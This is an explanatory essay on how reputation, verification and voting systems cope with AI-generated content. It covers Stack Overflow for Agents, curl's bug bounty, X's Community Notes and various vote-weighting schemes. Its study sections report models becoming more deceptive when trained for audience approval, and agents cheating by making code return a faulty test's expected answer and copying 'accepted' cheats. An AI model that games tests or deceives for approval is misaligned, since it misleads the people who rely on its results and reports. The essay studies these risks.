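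El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, studied what models do when they compete for an audience. The title refers to Scott Alexander's essay about competition that pushes everybody to sacrifice something they value. El and Zou trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. They told the models to stay truthful.

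Another model, GPT-4o mini, simulated an audience of 20 people with different personalities. Each simulated person read two versions of a message, explained their reactions and chose one. In the simpler of two training methods, the writing model learned to imitate the version that most of them preferred. In the other, it also learned to predict their comments. GPT-4o then checked new messages for deception by comparing them with the original product descriptions, biographies and articles.

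The study's abstract pairs some gains in approval with increases in deception from a different model or training method. The figures below instead take both results from the same model, trained with the method that included comments. A 5-point gain means the trained model won 55% of its contests against the untrained one.

| Setting | Model | Gain in approval (points) | Deceptive messages, before → after |
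|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% → 5.5% |

Deception increased in five of the six cases. In one sales pitch, the trained model invented a silicone watch case, although the product description didn't mention silicone. In a post about a bombing, it changed "at least 78" deaths to 80. The audience saw only the competing messages, so it couldn't have noticed either error.

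The largest increase was in disinformation, which rose from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. That is a 189% rise, but it means only about three more deceptive posts in every hundred. The increases in deceptive sales pitches were smaller, at three or four extra pitches among roughly 1,000 products.

Llama's social media posts won more approval and became more truthful, so competing for an audience doesn't always lead to deception. Some of the deception may also have been a side effect of training rather than something the audience rewarded. With the simpler training method, Qwen's share of deceptive sales pitches rose from 0.9% to 1.4%, but its approval rose by less than a tenth of a point.

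The models were small, and a simulated audience may not react as people do. El and Zou compared the simulated audience with real people in one case, using pairs of sales pitches from Llama before and after training. People chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%, close to the simulated result. They chose the pitch that made them more likely to buy the product and did not judge whether either pitch was true.

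## Can points be earned by checking answers instead of posting them?

In June 2026 Stack Overflow opened a second site, Stack Overflow for Agents, where AI coding agents can earn reputation by testing advice. These agents are programs that use a language model to write, run and fix code with little supervision. Rewarding tests should tie points more closely to correctness, if the agents really run them. But Stack Overflow can't see what happened on the tester's computer, so it has to rely on the agent's report, which is as easy to generate as an answer.

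Stack Overflow argued in its announcement that plausible answers had become easy to generate, but that it was still hard to find out which ones work. It also wanted to stop agents from solving the same problems repeatedly. An agent in San Francisco might spend 20 minutes on a bug that another agent in London fixed five minutes earlier, because neither can see the other's work.

### How does the new site work?

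The company describes four steps:

1. An agent searches the site before it starts work or when it gets stuck.
2. If it finds nothing and solves the problem alone, it drafts a post and shows the draft to its owner for review.
3. Agents or developers who later try the advice report what worked, what they had to change and under what conditions.
4. The site gathers these reports around the post, together with votes and replies, so that readers can see what others have tried.

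A post can be a question, a "TIL" ("today I learned") about a particular fix, or a "blueprint" (a design for a whole kind of system).

The third step is the main change from the original site, whose votes don't show whether anyone tried the answer. According to Stack Overflow's instructions for agents, an agent votes after judging a post by reading it, and verifies after applying the advice and observing the result. The site also gives posts a trust score, which agents can use to decide what to read first.

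According to the announcement, reputation comes from verification, "not creation". But under the instructions, authors can also gain reputation when other users' agents vote for their posts, so a post that reads well can earn some reputation from agents that never tried it.

An agent earns nothing for activity on its own posts. Only other users' agents count, so a person with ten agents shouldn't be able to earn points by having them verify one another. Someone who registered ten accounts with one agent each might still be able to earn points this way.

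Every agent has a human owner, who logs in with a Stack Overflow account. The company says this ties the agent's record to the owner's established reputation, but doesn't explain whether the owner loses points for the agent's bad posts. Owners don't need much reputation. A picture in the announcement shows an agent called JonnyFive, registered by the company's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, who had 101 points. That wasn't enough to downvote an answer on the original site under the old thresholds.

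It's also unclear how firmly the site enforces human review. InfoQ's *AI Coding Agents Get a Stack Overflow of Their Own* describes the owner's approval as a requirement, whereas the announcement describes an instruction to the agent. Either way, the owner may approve a draft without reading it.

### What have agents done there so far?

A few days after the launch, the front page of Stack Overflow's new site listed 172 agents, 144 posts and 61 votes, or fewer than one vote for every two posts. It gave no number for verifications. *Stack Overflow for Agents Saw Creation Rise Up to 10 Times* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported in October that people were creating agents at up to ten times the earlier rate, partly because of a ChatGPT plugin. These figures don't show how often agents tested anything or whether the most trusted advice works.

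Of the 144 early posts, 111 were TILs, 17 were questions and 16 were blueprints. The large share of TILs should make verification easier, because another agent can usually try the fix in a TIL within minutes. The faults in a blueprint may not appear until a system built from it has run for months. Stack Overflow sets its highest standard for blueprints, since a bad one could mislead every agent that builds that kind of system.

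Early criticism was mild and was more about the business than about whether verification works. InfoQ quotes a newsletter's question about how the service would stand out when so much knowledge is free, and points to cq, a similar open-source project from Mozilla.

### What stops an agent from inventing a test?

An agent might need twenty minutes to test a fix, but only seconds to claim without testing that it worked on a particular version of Linux. If both earn the same points, agents can earn points faster by making up results. Testing is also riskier because it involves running code from a post. Stack Overflow warns agents that posts may contain malicious instructions and that they shouldn't run code they haven't understood.

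One defence would be to repeat a random sample of the tests and fine anyone whose report turned out to be false. Suppose a report earns *g* points and the site has a probability *c* of catching a false one. Inventing reports stops paying when the fine is at least

*g*(1 − *c*) / *c*.

If the site repeats 5% of tests and every invented report is false, the fine must be 19 times the reward to cancel the expected gain from inventing reports. But most of the fixes that agents post probably work, so an agent that always reports success will usually be right by luck. If 90% of fixes work, repeating a test exposes an invented report only one time in ten, so the site catches only one invented report in 200. The fine must then be 199 times the reward, or 1,990 points for a ten-point report. That is a harsh penalty for an honest agent that made a mistake.

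The site could award more points for reports of failure, which are rarer and more informative, but agents would then have a reason to invent failures.

### Can an honest report be wrong?

A faulty fix can work once by chance. The one-line Python answer described earlier, `list(set(items))`, can scramble a list that should stay in order. An agent that tried it on three different names would see the right order about one time in six, and could then truthfully report that it worked. With ten different names, the chance would be about one in 3.6 million, so this slightly better test would almost certainly expose the fault.

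Other problems go away by themselves. Suppose a download fails because a server is overloaded, and someone posts a useless fix. A hundred agents apply it and try again, and 30 succeed because the server has recovered. If 80% of the agents that succeed report their results but only 20% of those that fail do, the post will show 24 successes and 14 failures. Readers would see a 63% success rate for a fix that does nothing. To discover that the fix is useless, some agents would have to try again without it and report those results too.

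Additional reports help less when they come from agents that share a model, because those agents tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two agents have a correlation of 0.5, the formula given earlier for voters implies that 50 agents provide about as much information as two independent ones. Epoch AI, a research group, found in November 2026 that recent models preferred their own output to better human work. This preference is mainly a problem for votes, since an agent that judges by reading may favour posts that resemble its own. Running the advice gives the agent a chance to find out that its judgement was wrong.

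### What do agents learn from an accepted cheat?

A site could run automatic tests itself instead of relying on reports, but agents can learn to pass the tests without solving the problem. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so every correct program failed it. The instructions told agents not to write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't finish. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed or report the faulty test, or it could cheat by making the program return the wrong answer that the test expected.

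When agents worked alone, 7% of them cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of one another's code. The record labelled a program "accepted" if it passed the tests the agents could see. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Telling agents how the site would score their work was enough to make many of them cheat, even without an example. When Vaid told single agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. In teams that had an empty record and weren't told this, 4 of 68 did.

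Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats. But a rejected cheat still shows other agents how to pass the test, and 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated themselves.

Warnings from honest agents worked much better before a cheat had been accepted. After a warning in the team's chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was unlabeled in the record, and 82% did if the cheat was marked as accepted. Corrections may therefore help much less on a site that awards points before inviting them.

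Most of these results come from one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Other models were less easily influenced, and Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. Every problem had a faulty test, which can't be true of most real work.

Agents on Stack Overflow's site are usually trying to fix a real program, so they have less reason to cheat. But an agent whose owner has told it to make a project's tests pass is in much the same position as the agents in the experiments. If it cheated, it could post the trick as a fix, and a second agent could truthfully report that the trick made the tests pass.

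### What can automatic tests check?

Vaid recommends marking code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, which make it harder to tailor code to particular inputs. For the Python question, a site could run each answer on hundreds of random lists and compare the results with those of a slow program known to be correct. The wrong answer would fail almost immediately, no matter how many readers liked it.

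But somebody has to write the tests, and they cover only what that person thought of. A program can pass them all and still be slow, insecure or impossible for anyone else to maintain.

Much good advice can't be tested. If a small company asks which database to use, it may take years to find out how its choice turned out, and it will never find out how the alternative would have done. A site that gave points only for answers that pass tests would attract answers mainly to questions where testing is possible.

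A single reputation score also doesn't show how thorough the checking was. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) note in *AgentReputation* that verification ranges from light automatic checks to costly expert review, and that skill at one kind of task doesn't reliably carry over to another. An agent could build a high score by confirming hundreds of easy installation tips, then use that score to vouch for a security fix. In its article *How Attackers Game AI Agent Reputation Systems and How to Stop Them*, the security company Halborn suggests keeping a separate score for each kind of task.

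### Could experts check only the most promising answers?

*UQ* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) combined automatic screening with human experts to check answers to hard questions that had no known answer. It selected 500 questions from about 3 million unanswered ones on Stack Exchange sites. Each had to be at least two years old and have a minimum number of views and upvotes. Language models then removed questions that were vague, too easy or impossible to answer objectively, and people made the final selection. Votes were used to help choose the questions, but not to screen the answers.

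When a model answers one of these questions, other models look for reasons to reject the answer. They check its facts and logic, and whether someone could work out the original question from the answer alone. They can repeat each check several times and require a majority or unanimous verdict. Experts then examine the answers that pass, and a model gets credit in the ranking only when people confirm its answer is correct.

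Awarding points for checking answers depends on answers being easier to judge than to produce. Nie and colleagues tested this on 500 exam questions with known answers and found that as models improved, their judging improved faster than their answering. Still, the researchers warn that the automatic checks are "often wrong".

Imperfect screening can save experts a lot of reading. Suppose 50 out of 1,000 answers are correct, and the screening passes 80% of the correct ones and 10% of the wrong ones. The experts then read 135 answers instead of 1,000, of which 40 are correct and 95 are wrong. However, they never see the other ten correct answers.

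In 2025 the best model's answers passed the screening on 15% of the questions, and people had already confirmed some of those answers. Today's models would probably do better, which would give the experts more to read. Every question still needs somebody who knows the subject well enough to judge the answers. In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean can do much of the checking, although someone has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question.

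UQ doesn't solve the problem of advice without a test, because its filters removed questions without an objective answer.

### Does good work survive?

On Wikipedia, later editors can keep or remove what earlier ones wrote. In *A Content-Driven Reputation System for the Wikipedia*, Adler and de Alfaro (2007) proposed a reputation score based on these decisions instead of votes or ratings. Authors gain reputation when their changes last and lose it when others quickly undo them.

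One of their measures compares three versions of a page: *v*₀ before the author's edit, *v*₁ just after it, and *v*₂ after somebody else's later edit. If *d* is the amount of text that differs between two versions, the edit scores

[*d*(*v*₀, *v*₂) − *d*(*v*₁, *v*₂)] / *d*(*v*₀, *v*₁).

The score is 1 if the later editor leaves the edit alone and −1 if they undo it completely. If someone adds 100 words and the next editor deletes 30 of them, the score is (70 − 30) / 100, or 0.4.

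Adler and de Alfaro calculated author reputations for the entire Italian and French Wikipedias and found that they helped predict the quality of future edits. Changes by authors with low reputations were more likely than average to be rated poor by human judges and undone by later editors.

But an editor who corrects only a comma gives earlier authors nearly full credit, even without checking any facts. An invented date in a well-written paragraph can survive until someone looks it up. Clumsy writing used to draw editors' attention to weak passages, but generated text is seldom clumsy.

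The method also fits Stack Overflow less well than Wikipedia, because different people's answers stay on the page together and a good answer doesn't have to replace a bad one. An answer's survival would often mean only that nobody had deleted it.

### Would it help to pay later?

A site could hold back points until an answer has been public for a while, or take them back if someone finds a mistake. How much this helps depends on how quickly people find mistakes. If a wrong answer has a 2% chance each week of being exposed, only 15% of wrong answers will be exposed within eight weeks, and 65% within a year. But holding back points for a year would also make honest newcomers wait that long for their first points.

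Stack Overflow lets users keep the points they earned from some deleted posts, because good answers can go out of date. A rule for taking points back would need to distinguish outdated answers from ones that were wrong from the start.

Halborn suggests making scores expire unless their owners earn them again, and requiring anyone who vouches for an agent to put down a deposit that they lose if the agent misbehaves. The deposit penalizes careless vouching, but somebody still has to decide whether the agent misbehaved.

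### What happened when curl stopped paying?

The curl project, which makes free software for transferring data over the internet, removed its reward altogether. Curl has perhaps thirty billion installations. In April 2019 the project began a bug bounty, which paid people who found security vulnerabilities. By the time the bounty ended on 31 January 2026, it had led to 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and paid more than $100,000 in rewards, according to daniel.haxx.se, the blog of curl's founder Daniel Stenberg.

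The curl project already paid bounties only for vulnerabilities that its security team had confirmed. The program still attracted bad reports because reporters lost almost nothing when an attempt failed. The average reward was about $1,150. If a generated report took five minutes and had a 2% chance of success, it was worth $23 on average, or $276 an hour, and the security team had to investigate the 98% of such reports that failed.

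Before closing the bounty, Stenberg asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI. According to LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, that worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting they had used it. People he banned could return with new accounts the next day, and public shaming helped only a little. He decided against charging a fee, partly because it would have kept out some people with real vulnerabilities to report.

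The reports then changed in a way that Stenberg hadn't expected.

| Period | Number of reports | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | less than half the 2025 rate | above 15% |
| 2025, with a bounty | more than double earlier years | below 5% |
| Spring 2026, without a bounty | about double 2025 | 15–16% |

The spring figures come from daniel.haxx.se's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), which also notes that almost every report now involved AI. The figures show that curl was receiving more than six times as many reports of real vulnerabilities as in 2025, and nearly 80% more reports that weren't vulnerabilities, though many of those described genuine bugs.

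Ending the bounty probably wasn't the main reason for the improvement. In an informal poll, maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they had seen the same trend. Removing a reward also doesn't explain why people would send more reports, while better AI models would account for the rise in both number and quality.

The money may not explain the earlier flood either. Stenberg suspected it was a large part of the cause, but figures from HackerOne, the company that hosted the bounty, showed little or no increase at other open-source projects that also paid. Reports to curl did fall sharply for a few weeks after the bounty ended, but the project moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub at the same time, so it's impossible to separate the two effects.

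By October, the problem had become too many accurate reports. In *Daniel's week*, Stenberg (2026) described receiving about ten a day for several days. From 26 October, curl asked people to report less serious vulnerabilities publicly so that more volunteers could help assess them. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg acknowledges that this gives attackers slightly more time to exploit them. The project also limited each contributor to two open code changes at a time, whether or not they used AI.

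In November, curl received 45 claimed vulnerabilities from Anthropic's automated scanner in one email. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) reports that the team confirmed five of them, or 11%, and classed 36 as ordinary bugs. Three weren't bugs, and one had the problem backwards, so its recommended change would have created the vulnerability it described. The 11% isn't directly comparable with the spring figures because curl had since raised its bar for minor vulnerabilities.

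The reports came with code that reproduced the problems, which would once have taken a person a lot of work to write. Such code can show that a program misbehaves, but not that the fault would matter to anyone, so the maintainers had to judge that for each of the 45. Two weeks later, eleven of the bugs were still unfixed.

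## Can votes be counted in a way that favours accuracy?

A site that can't test every answer can still change how it counts votes. A better formula can't supply knowledge that no voter has, but it helps when voters' mistakes follow a pattern, such as favouring their own political side, or when some voters know more than others and the site can tell which ones do.

The largest working example is Community Notes, X's system for correcting misleading posts. Volunteers write short notes and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note under the post only if people who usually disagree with one another find it helpful, a method known as bridging. Meta and TikTok have introduced similar systems.

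### How does bridging work?

The project began in 2021 as Birdwatch, when X was still called Twitter. Its formula, which Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, set out in full, predicts how rater *u* will rate note *n*:

*r* = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ

A rating is 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful". *μ* is the base rate for all ratings, *i*ᵤ is the rater's leniency, and *i*ₙ is the note's helpfulness. The last term multiplies the rater's viewpoint by the note's, so it raises the prediction when they are on the same side and lowers it when they are on opposite sides. The computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the ratings, without being given anyone's side, and raters who tend to agree end up with similar viewpoint values.

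X shows a note if its helpfulness, *i*ₙ, is at least 0.40. According to Laprevotte's *Needs More Ratings* (2026), the current rules also require the note's viewpoint to lie between −0.5 and 0.5. The fitting process penalises large helpfulness values five times as heavily as large viewpoint values, so it attributes approval to shared viewpoint where possible. Laprevotte calculates that the penalty on helpfulness works like adding about nine imaginary ratings of zero helpfulness to every note.

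For example, suppose the base rate is 0.2, all raters are equally lenient, and their viewpoints are either 0.8 or −0.8. Two notes each get 20 ratings, 16 of them "helpful".

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings from one side | 8 helpful, 2 not | 16 helpful |
| Ratings from the other side | 8 helpful, 2 not | 4 not helpful |
| Approval | 80% | 80% |
| Note's viewpoint | 0 | 0.625 |
| Helpfulness before the penalty | 0.6 | 0.3 |
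| Helpfulness after the penalty | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Result | shown | not shown |

An ordinary vote count would score Notes A and B the same. Note A's average rating is 0.8, which is 0.6 above the base rate, and viewpoint explains none of the difference. The penalty has the effect of adding nine imaginary ratings to the 20 real ones, so Note A's helpfulness is 0.6 × 20/29, or 0.41. Note B's ratings are 0.8 above the base rate on one side and 0.2 below it on the other. A viewpoint of 0.625 accounts for 0.5 in each direction, which leaves 0.3 for helpfulness, or 0.21 after the penalty. These figures ignore the smaller penalty on viewpoints, which makes little difference here.

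The penalty also delays good notes. With ten ratings in the same proportions, Note A would score only 0.32. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that met X's other main conditions and found that a third would pass if they kept getting ratings like the ones they already had. Many will never pass, because 44% of the older notes in that third received no more ratings from established raters after the first day.

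He proposes publishing a note when, on both sides, it has at least as much support as several notes that X has already published, and no more opposition. In a replay of 857,256 notes, this rule published about three-quarters of the notes that X had published, a median of 0.9 hours earlier. It also published 35,945 notes that X had not. Raters liked these about as much as the notes that only X's formula had published, but nobody checked whether they were more or less accurate.

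### Are the published notes accurate?

Notes about vaccines on X seem to be mostly accurate. CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say* describes a study of 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines. Reviewers, including a virologist and an infectious-disease doctor, judged 97% of the notes accurate, 2% partly accurate and 0.5% inaccurate. But there are plenty of good sources on vaccines, and CIDRAP gives no matching figure for rejected notes, so it's unclear how much the vote-counting formula contributed to this accuracy.

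Wojcik and colleagues, who worked at Twitter, compared bridging with a simpler rule, under which a note needed 84% of its ratings to be "helpful". They showed misleading posts to survey participants, some with a note and some without. Notes chosen by the simpler rule made people 22% less likely to agree with the post's claim, and notes chosen by bridging made them 41% less likely. However, the survey measured what readers believed, and a persuasive note can change beliefs even if it is inaccurate.

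Bridging also leaves many accurate notes unpublished. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of how the system works in different languages, cites a Center for Countering Digital Hate report which found that 74% of accurate notes correcting election misinformation never appeared. *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026), in The Straits Times, reports that the ratings company NewsGuard found no notes on 93.1% of the false posts it checked about the November 2026 US midterms. Nobody may have written notes for some of those posts, so the formula may not be responsible for the whole figure.

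In *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured how often the formula itself fails by running X's published code on simulated ratings, for which they knew how helpful each note really was. When every rater rated every note, the formula missed 1.3% of the helpful notes. When the ratings were as sparse and uneven as on X, it missed more than 40%, even though all the raters were honest.

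Once about 12% of the simulated raters consistently marked helpful notes as unhelpful, the formula published no helpful notes at all. X removes raters who often disagree with the final result, but above that share, the hostile raters had changed the results enough that their ratings looked normal. The simulated raters followed the formula's assumptions, so these percentages aren't estimates of what happens on X. But the simulation does suggest that the formula needs far more ratings than most notes get.

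### What does agreement across camps leave out?

Bridging can fail when one camp is right about a note, because it treats disagreement between camps as a reflection of their biases. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes a rumour that officials were rigging the count against Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles. The rumour began with screenshots of a news agency's results page, taken while the agency was updating the totals. California's governor, the agency and law enforcement all disputed the claim. People and AI programs wrote notes correcting it, but none of the notes got enough agreement to appear.

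The opposite error happens when both camps believe the same false thing. The faulty one-line Python answer had 20 upvotes and three downvotes, and nothing about it appeals to one political side more than the other. In the example above, a note rated the same way would score about 0.48 and pass easily. Bridging would miss the error because it corrects for loyalty, and most of the people who upvoted that answer were careless rather than loyal to a side.

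Raters can have loyalties besides political ones. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) refitted the formula to 213 million ratings, placing every rater and note on two viewpoint scales instead of one. The first scale matched left and right. The second was largely independent of the first, and the researchers interpret it as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and hardly divided left from right, X had published 71.5% of those that didn't divide raters on the second scale either, but only 11.7% of those that divided them most.

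Adding the second viewpoint to the formula wouldn't be enough to publish the rest, because their helpfulness scores stayed just as low. Some may also be worse notes. No formula can settle whether a note must win over people who distrust health agencies before it can correct a health claim, so X would have to decide.

### What happened when AI started writing notes?

X began admitting AI writers to Community Notes in September 2025, though only people can rate the notes. The R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes* reports that by March 2026, AI had written 7.4% of all notes since the change, and X had shown 18.0% of the AI notes, compared with 8.9% of those written by people. Indicator found that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of the notes visible to readers in the first three weeks of May 2026.

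Indicator described the people behind AI notes as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers. By October, DiResta was reporting that X itself ran the six AI writers that dominated the system. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on Community Notes, say in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that their own program wrote 52% of the notes shown in June.

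The program is designed to win raters' approval at every stage. One of its two writing models was trained on data about which notes people had found helpful. Another model rejects drafts that it predicts raters won't approve. After submitting a note, the program checks the ratings every minute and may delete the note after as few as three ratings. It also has some protection against errors, including a check that compares pictures in a post with those in the cited source.

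X's limits on how many notes AI writers can submit also reward approval. The limit depends on a writer's success rate, which is the number of their notes shown minus the number raters rejected, divided by their total number of notes. A writer with a 10% success rate can submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% can submit 500.

In 2025, before the first AI writer started, Li, De and colleagues warned in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* of "helpfulness hacking", in which a model learns to write polished, neutral-sounding notes that aren't true. Several of the researchers worked on Community Notes at X. The danger is the same as in Wen and colleagues' experiment with training on approval.

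The most detailed evidence comes from *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), for which Li and Bakker ran their own AI writer on X for three months. They compared its 1,614 notes with 1,332 that people had written about the same posts. Raters on the left, right and centre all rated the AI's notes higher on average, and the difference was largest in the centre.

Raters can also tick reasons for their rating, which show what they liked. Each figure below is the average share of ratings in which raters ticked that reason, counting only ratings where it was available.

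| Reason ticked | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Good sources | 58.2% | 51.2% |
| Unbiased language | 48.3% | 45.5% |
| Argumentative or biased | 15.4% | 22.3% |
| Note not needed | 36.6% | 25.7% |
| Incorrect | 24.0% | 22.6% |

The AI's notes did better on sources and tone, but there was no significant difference in how often critical raters called them incorrect. Early helpfulness hacking would look roughly like this, but so would the work of a careful, polite and equally accurate writer. The websites the AI cited were more reliable on average, according to independent ratings of news sources, which favours the second explanation.

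All of these studies measure raters' approval, and none reports an expert check of whether the AI's notes were true. So they can't show whether AI writers have made the published notes more or less accurate.

Since February 2026, X has also let raters suggest changes to AI-drafted notes. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, found that the AI was most likely to adopt factual corrections and added context. The notes improved most when a suggestion challenged the main claim. This improvement was also measured by raters' scores, but raters who object in writing at least explain what is wrong, which they can't do with a downvote. X showed these joint notes less often than notes by people or AI alone, mainly because too few people rated them.

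### What if voters also predict the vote?

Another approach is to look for a minority that knows something the majority doesn't. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017), Drazen Prelec, Sebastian Seung and John McCoy proposed asking each voter for an answer and for the share of other people they expect to agree with it. The winner is the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that gets more votes than people predicted.

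Suppose voters have to say whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. It's the state's largest city, and 65% say yes. On average, voters expect 75% to say yes. "No" wins because it gets 35% of the votes, more than the 25% voters predicted. "No" is correct, because the capital is Harrisburg.

The method works because people who know about Harrisburg also know that many others don't, while those who wrongly say yes have no reason to expect so many people to say no. If the first group expects 66% to say yes and the second expects 80%, the average prediction is about 75%.

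The researchers tested the rule on questions about state capitals and general knowledge, as well as on doctors' judgements of skin lesions and estimates of art prices. The rule made about 21% fewer errors than majority voting.

The rule might also catch the faulty Python answer. Twenty of its 23 voters, or 87%, approved of it. If voters had predicted 95% approval on average, "wrong" would have won because it received 13% of the votes, more than the predicted 5%. But this result depends on three voters, and everyone would have to make a prediction as well as vote. Voters could also cheat by rejecting a correct answer and predicting that nearly everybody would approve of it. There seems to be no published test of the rule on a question-and-answer site.

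The rule fails if voters get their opinions from the same source. Suppose 90 out of 100 voters ask the same chatbot, which gives them a wrong answer, and the other ten guess, so there is no informed minority for the rule to pick out. If voters predict that 80% will choose the chatbot's answer, it is more popular than predicted and wins.

### Can a site pay voters for honest reports?

Peer prediction is a way to reward honest reports when nobody can check them. Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser described it in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (2005). A site uses one person's report to forecast what another will report about the same thing, then pays the first person according to the forecast's accuracy rather than simply for agreeing with the majority.

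For example, suppose half of all answers are correct, and a quick test succeeds on 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. If one tester reports success, the chance that a second tester will also see success is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%. If the first reports failure, it's 32%. The site pays the first tester

10 × (1 − *e*²)

points, where *e* is the gap between the forecast and the second report, counting success as 1 and failure as 0.

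A tester who has seen a failure can expect 7.8 points for reporting it and 6.5 for claiming success, as long as the other tester is honest. The scoring therefore rewards honesty without any check on which answers are correct. This scoring method would suit the verification reports on Stack Overflow's site for agents.

However, people can earn more points by not testing at all. If everyone asks the same chatbot whether an answer works and repeats its verdict, their reports always match, and each person gets 9.0 points. Someone who runs the test and correctly reports a failure that the chatbot missed gets only 5.4, so the scoring would discourage the one person who had useful information.

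People do exploit this weakness. In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Alice Gao, Andrew Mao and colleagues had people play a repeated online game with payments based on peer prediction. Players learned to coordinate on reports that contained no useful information, while most players without such payments were consistently honest.

### Should better voters count for more?

A simpler method is to test voters on questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do well. If voters make independent mistakes, the best weight for someone who is right with probability *p* is

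log(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

With natural logarithms, a voter who is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. One 90% voter therefore outweighs five 60% voters. A voter who is right half the time has a weight of zero.

The potential gain is large. In the earlier example of experts leaving a site, the majority of the remaining voters was right about 48% of the time. If the site counted only the 11 experts who stayed, the majority would be right about 99% of the time. These figures are invented, and real experts sometimes make the same mistakes as each other, but few other changes to how votes are counted could help as much.

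The site would need enough test questions to tell experts from guessers. Someone who guesses on ten yes-or-no questions has about a 5% chance of getting at least eight right, so a short test would let in a lot of guessers. Each subject would also need its own questions. Voters could ask a chatbot for the answers.

Many sites avoid this work by judging voters against other voters. LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and AI, gives more weight to votes from users with high "karma", a reputation score that itself comes from votes. The original Birdwatch formula counted only raters whose early ratings matched the provisional result at least 66% of the time. This can remove vandals, but it also removes people who are right when most others are wrong.

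Counting votes this way may also teach people to conform. Since September 2022, contributors' ratings have had to match the final results often enough before they can write notes. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditing the Auditors* that the share of raters in the minority camp fell from 41.6% to 36.2% after this change. Among 1,202 people who were active both before and after it, ratings also became less closely tied to viewpoint. Elon Musk took over Twitter in October 2022, so other changes may have contributed.

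Alimohammadi and colleagues suggest weighting raters by consistency instead. Their method first accounts for each note's helpfulness and each rater's leniency and viewpoint, then measures how much the rater's remaining errors vary. A rater whose errors have half the variance counts twice as much, even if they often disagree with the majority. This method predicted new ratings better than X's formula. But a rater can be consistently wrong, and a method that predicts ratings well may not predict which notes are true.

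### Should "well made" and "I agree" be separate votes?

An upvote can mean that an answer is clear, that it seems right, or that it worked. Since 2022, LessWrong has let readers cast two separate votes on a comment. One is for overall quality and affects the author's karma and the comment's position on the page. The other records whether the reader agrees and affects neither. This lets readers reward a good argument for a conclusion they reject, and lets others see when a popular comment is disputed.

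A programming site would probably want to reverse these roles by offering one vote for "well explained" and another for "I ran this and it worked", and ranking answers by the second. The readers who upvoted the faulty Python answer without running it could then have praised its simplicity without claiming that it worked, if they were honest.

No published study seems to have measured whether LessWrong's system made its scores more accurate. The nearest evidence is mixed. Li and Bakker's raters judged qualities separately: they preferred the AI's sources and tone but called its notes incorrect no less often. But asking for a separate accuracy score didn't significantly improve the judgements of Wu and Aji's crowd workers. A second button lets readers record what they know about an answer's accuracy, but it doesn't help them check the answer.
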